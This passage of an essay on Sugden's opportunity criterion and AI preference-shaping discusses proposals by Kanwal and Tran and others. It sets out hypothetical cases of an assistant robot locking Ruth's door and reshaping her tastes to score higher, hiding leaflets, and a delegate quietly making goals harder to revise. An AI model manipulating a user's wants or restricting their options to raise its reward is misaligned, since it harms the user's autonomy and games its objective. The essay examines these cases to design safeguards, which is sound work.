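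Without traders, the price of wine rises from 1/3 to 3, and everyone consumes half a unit in each period. Traders who foresee this will buy wine early and sell it later, and competition among them brings the price to 1 in both periods. Each person then sells half a unit of wine in the first period and buys half a unit in the second. They consume a quarter of a unit in the first period and three quarters in the second, and the traders make no profit.

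The result is different with a single trader. Suppose the trader buys wine at 0.50 and sells it at about 1.23. People sell a quarter of a unit each and later buy it back, and the trader keeps about 18% of all their money. This fails the first condition of Sugden's criterion, because people's trades no longer balance. So the criterion can identify the exploitation, but preventing it takes competition. A person who relies on one AI assistant for most decisions may have no competing assistant to turn to.

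### The responsible person

A market that serves people's changing wants is attractive only if those people should accept their later wants as their own. Sugden describes planning on a Friday to spend Saturday cleaning the patio, then waking up to sunshine and going to the seaside for crab sandwiches instead. The café owner had read the weather forecast and bought extra crab for Saturday's customers, some of whom didn't yet expect to want it.

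On this view, a person is a series of selves, one for each moment of choice, and each self has authority over its own decisions. The responsible person regards all these decisions as "my" choices, including ones that their earlier self would have disliked. Having more options can then never be a loss, because whatever the later self picks is the person's own choice. The traveller who buys the bun has got what they wanted at the time.

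Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, objects that this is not a convincing role model, since people who are unsure of their future preferences sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices. In a reply under the same title, Sugden concedes that some people want outside limits, for instance on addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for them. Markets can't be relied on to provide such limits, because people can also buy ways around them. But Sugden thinks these cases are exceptional and that most people with inconsistent preferences don't want to be constrained.

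Schubert also suggests judging institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden asks whether you would rather do your weekly shopping at a supermarket that stocks everything you usually buy, or at a shop selling only exotic products you have never tried. Most people would choose the supermarket, so the opportunity to learn can't replace the opportunity to get what one wants, though it could supplement it.

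Another problem is that the criterion often gives no answer. Thoma notes that it ranks one person's menus only when one menu contains the other, so it can't settle whether the town should dam its river. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021), extends a later version of the criterion to compare how much opportunity different economic systems provide. That goes beyond the original yes-or-no test, but comparing whole economic systems is still quite different from choosing between a kettle and a front-door key.

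Set inclusion also doesn't depend on how the options are presented. Two cafeterias with the same snacks on different shelves have identical menus, even if their customers choose different snacks. Something has to go at eye level, so whoever arranges the shelves will influence what people pick without adding or removing anything.

### When the system changes what people want

An AI assistant can influence people for much longer than a cafeteria shelf can, and it may change what they want as well as what they pick. Suppose Ruth values a trip to the park at 10 and an afternoon with the radio at 4. The robot locks the front door and finds her programmes she likes more and more. After a few months she values the radio at 11 and the park at 3:

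| | By her old wants | By her new wants |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked: radio only | 4 | 11 |
| Door open: radio or park | 10 | 11 |

The locked door is no loss to her, judged by her new wants. If the robot's score depends on whatever she wants at the end, it gets 11 for locking the door and changing her tastes, but only 10 for opening the door and leaving her tastes alone. This resembles the case of Bob, the would-be doctor who came to prefer farming, except that here the robot causes the change.

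As with Bob, effective freedom counts the loss if the old preferences stay on the list of candidates. But Foster takes that list as given, and a footnote leaves open whether nature, the person or the person's mother selects the preference that takes effect. Foster recognises that this matters to whether the process of choosing was free, which the ranking isn't designed to measure. If a robot could bring about almost any preference, a cautious designer would have to list them all, and effective freedom would reduce to set inclusion.

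In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers need to model how preferences change. They describe an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues to allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function. Doing nothing always passes this test, but very few other policies may pass it. For example, teaching someone to love opera fails because the lessons are a waste of time judged by the person's old tastes, even though they enrich the person's life judged by the new ones.

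Kanwal and Tran suggest several other limits. One caps how far a person's expected preferences under the system can differ from what they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total over time. The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of difference and the caps. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

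A cap on how much the robot may change Ruth's wants can still allow her to lose something. Suppose the robot hides every leaflet about evening classes, and Ruth wouldn't have read them this year anyway. Her wants are the same as they would have been without the robot, so nothing counts toward the cap. But she has lost a way of finding out that she might like something else.

### Protecting the capacity to revise one's wants

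Two proposals from 2026 try to protect that capacity directly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that an AI delegate could faithfully pursue someone's stated objective while gradually making it harder for them to revise that objective. It holds that people's agency depends not only on getting what they appear to want, but also on having meaningful options, understanding the consequences, and being able to refuse, leave, or change their goals.

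Kanwal and Tran connect this with empowerment. They think that when a system is unsure what someone wants, or finds that the person's wants conflict, it should put more weight on preserving the person's ability to shape their own future. Measuring what the person can do in the outside world isn't enough, because the system's actions also affect what the person believes and wants. The state in their model therefore includes the person's beliefs and preferences as well as the world, and all three change in response to what the system does and how it presents things.

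They leave the details of this measure open. The obvious approach is to apply channel capacity to Ruth's later wants instead of to later states of the world. The measure would have to track how much her own actions, such as trying a class, asking a friend or turning the radio off, affect what she later wants. Counting the wants she might come to have would repeat the mistake of the moving walkway, because if her tastes follow whatever the robot plays, she may pass through many tastes without controlling any.

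That requires a model of how people come to want things, which has to predict what Ruth would learn from an evening class even if she never attends it. The designer also has to decide which wants count as different. Otherwise, a robot could be counted as expanding her capacity when it only makes it easy for her to switch between five kinds of tea. The system also can't observe her beliefs or preferences directly, so it has to infer them from behaviour it is already influencing.

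It is also hard to avoid judging which changes are good and which are bad. Ruth could change what she wants by taking up an addictive drug, but few people would want a robot to keep that option open to preserve her capacity to change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that protecting someone's agency may sometimes require intervention, for example when the person is already addicted. They also acknowledge that a model of preference change can't by itself determine which changes are improvements.

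The approach doesn't require Ruth's preferences to be coherent. Her preferences about Sundays can be circular, and she can still notice this and change her mind. But the designer needs to know much more about her psychology than a ranking of three places would reveal. Kanwal and Tran think simpler models may be adequate where a system's influence is slight and brief, but they want stronger guarantees from systems that stay with people for a long time and adapt to them individually.
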